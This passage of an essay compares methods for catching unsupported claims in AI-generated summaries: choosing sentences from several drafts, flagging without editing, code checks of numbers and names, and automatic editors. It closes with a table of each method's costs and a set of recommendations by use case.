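The second part stops it from choosing the same fact twice. The best-performing version uses a more elaborate formula for the same purpose. The program then arranges the sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble, and nobody rewrites them.

In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of news summaries, with only one person judging each pair, people preferred the selected version 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. Average ratings for consistency with the source rose from 4.03 to 4.47 out of 5, while coherence fell slightly, from 4.42 to 4.36.

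The automatic scores rose much more. For Llama 3 8B on groups of news articles, the MiniCheck score went from 60 to 83. Wang and colleagues warn that the selector already uses an automatic estimate of support, so related measures will tend to favour its choices. For the same model on single articles, overlap with human-written summaries dropped by about a third. Human raters found the selected summaries more relevant, so the drop may only reflect different wording, but a selector that prefers safe sentences could also leave out the main point.

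False alarms do much less harm here than in editing. Take the Leiden checker again, with 2% of claims unsupported. It accepts 14% of the unsupported claims and 73% of the supported ones, so a summary made only from claims it accepts would have an error rate of

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.14}{0.02 \times 0.14 + 0.98 \times 0.73} \approx 0.4\%$$

Deleting every flagged claim from a single summary would give the same rate, but it would also remove more than a quarter of the text. With several drafts, the program can fill the gap with other sentences. This seems to me the best argument for selecting sentences from several drafts instead of editing one, because a checker can still be good enough for selection when it is too imprecise to be trusted with deletions.

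The method can't recover a fact that no draft includes, and an error that the checker accepts may appear in several drafts. Sentences from different drafts may also fit together badly. If a draft makes a claim in one sentence and qualifies it in the next, the selector might keep the claim and drop the qualification.

### Flagging claims without editing them

The simplest alternative is to flag unsupported claims and leave the text unchanged. Flags can't introduce errors into a summary, and a reviewer who decides a flag is wrong can move on without undoing an edit. The summary also stays as the model wrote it, which matters if someone later has to work out who changed what.

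At the speeds in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a reviewer would need 2.6 hours to check the 283 flags in the 2% example against short passages, and would find at most 17 errors, or one every nine minutes. Checking all 1,000 claims against the full source would take almost 13 hours. Flags save a lot of time, provided the reviewer doesn't start to ignore them after many false alarms.

Flags are less useful when no one reviews them. A program can withhold a flagged summary or have the model write another, but if the checker often raised false alarms, the program would reject almost every summary.

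### Checks that need no language model

Ordinary code can check anything in a summary that has an exact form, such as a number, against the source. Suppose a summary of the migraine trial says that 400 adults took part and had 35% fewer migraine days after 12 weeks. A short program extracts 400, 35 and 12, searches the source for each, and finds that 35 is missing. It gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run.

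*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a system for medical-device documents that makes this comparison in both directions for dates, numbers and identifiers. A value that appears only in the output may be made up, and one that appears only in the input may have been left out by mistake. In the migraine example, checking the input's numbers against the summary could also show that the summary fails to mention that a third of the participants stopped taking the drug, provided the program recognises "a third" as a number.

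*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses rules to check the facts in a clinical summary, such as diagnoses, medicines and test results, against the patient's record, including their values and times. This can catch a correct value with the wrong date, which a plain search for numbers would accept. But the method depends on a program that recognises medical terms, and clinicians had to review the extracted facts.

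Names and references are even easier to check if there is a complete list of valid ones. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a system that explains structured data about credit cards and uses code to check that every card name and cited piece of evidence exists. In 150 texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited one piece of evidence that didn't exist and GPT-4o-mini cited six. After one round of repair, the counts were zero and four. GPT-4o-mini's result shows why a program should run the check again after a repair.

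Exact comparison is too strict for ordinary prose, however. *EpiNarrate* (2026), which covers summaries of epidemic projections, lists the differences a number check has to tolerate:

- rounding, such as 5% for 4.8%
- signs, such as "a 16.6% reduction" for −16.6%
- simple arithmetic, such as 78,487 for the difference between 208,683 and 130,196.

Its check uses a language model to allow for these. Before writing each point, the summariser also has to write down the rows, values and calculations behind it, and the system saves these notes for later inspection. Code could check much of that arithmetic too.

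The larger weakness is that a number can appear in the source and still be wrong in the summary. A plain search would accept a summary that swaps the sales figures for two years. Code can confirm that a quotation is exact, but not that the summary uses it fairly. A link checker can confirm that a page exists, but not that it is relevant to the claim.

### The case for keeping an editor

An editing tool works on any model's output without retraining the model. Most of the strongest models in late 2026 are closed, so customers usually can't train them freely, read their internal signals or change how they choose words. Many people also receive summaries from somebody else's system and have no control over how it writes them. They can still run an editing tool on the summary if they have the source.

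A good editing tool also shows its evidence, which gives a reviewer some of the benefit of a linked summary. A team can replace its checker whenever a better one comes out, while a summariser trained with the old checker keeps what it learned from it.

The argument that precision falls when summaries contain fewer errors applies mostly to checkers that flag a lot. GenAudit rarely flags correct text, so its measured precision stayed close to 90% even on GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries, which had the fewest errors. An editor like this misses most errors but does little damage to correct text.

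Even at its strictest threshold, the Leiden checker would raise about 188 false alarms for 16 true flags in the 2% example. Screening whole answers first helps more than a stricter threshold, because the Leiden detector flagged 78.5% of faulty answers and only 10% of clean ones. If errors fall at random among answers of eight or nine claims, running that detector before the checker would cut the false alarms from 266 to about 50 and the true flags from 17 to about 13, so still only about one flag in five would be correct.

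An editor can also be too careful, like the system by Xie and Ni, which corrected almost nothing.

The alternatives also need checkers more often than their descriptions suggest. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues got their training pairs from a detector, Harary and colleagues consult a checker at every word, and Wang and colleagues use one to rank sentences. If the checker overlooks a certain kind of error, all three methods will tend to leave it in. Guan's system also uses a checker to catch sentences that go beyond their quotations. Every claim in its output had a link, but people found that 11% of the claims weren't fully supported. Readers who don't open the links may be worse off than if there were none.

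### Which method for which job?

| Method | Catches or prevents | Misses | Costs | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the summariser | Kinds of error marked in the training data | Errors the detector overlooked; contradictions, in the clinical study | One round of training | A model one can train, and many documents |
| Checking during writing | Unsupported words, before more text builds on them | Many errors early in a sentence | 1.4 to 2.9 times the writing time | The model's logits |
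| Quotations and links | Claims with no source passage; some conflicts between sources | Passages that don't support the claim | About 8 times one model call | A model that copies accurately |
| Choosing among drafts | Errors that some drafts avoid | Errors the checker accepts; facts missing from every draft | Several drafts and their scoring | A checker |
| Flags only | Errors that both checker and reviewer notice | Errors in unmarked text, unless somebody reads it | The reviewer's time | A reviewer |
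| Ordinary code | Numbers, names, quotations and links that don't exist in the source or list | Correct values in the wrong place | Very little | Rules for rounding, units and other names |
| Editing afterwards | Many kinds of unsupported claim | Errors the checker accepts | A check and a rewrite, plus some damage to correct text | The source, a checker and preferably a reviewer |

For bulk summaries that nobody reviews, the choice of summariser comes first because it can matter more than anything added later. Code checks need little enough computing to run on every summary, and if a summary fails one, the program should withhold it or write a new one. Choosing among several drafts looks safer than automatic editing, and a team that runs its own open model can also check each summary as the model writes it. An automatic editor is worth adding only if an audit of similar summaries shows that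 it fixes clearly more than it damages.

Professionals who review each summary, such as journalists or analysts, would probably benefit most from short linked passages, because these make every claim quicker to verify, including those no checker has flagged. Suggested edits are also useful here, since the reviewer can reject bad ones.

Summaries of medical, legal and other high-stakes records need more caution. Important values should come with exact quotations, and code should compare every dose, date and name with the source. A checker can then flag any other claims that look unsupported, but a person should make any changes and read the whole summary against the source. If there isn't time for that, it would be safer to give people the relevant source passages than an unchecked summary.
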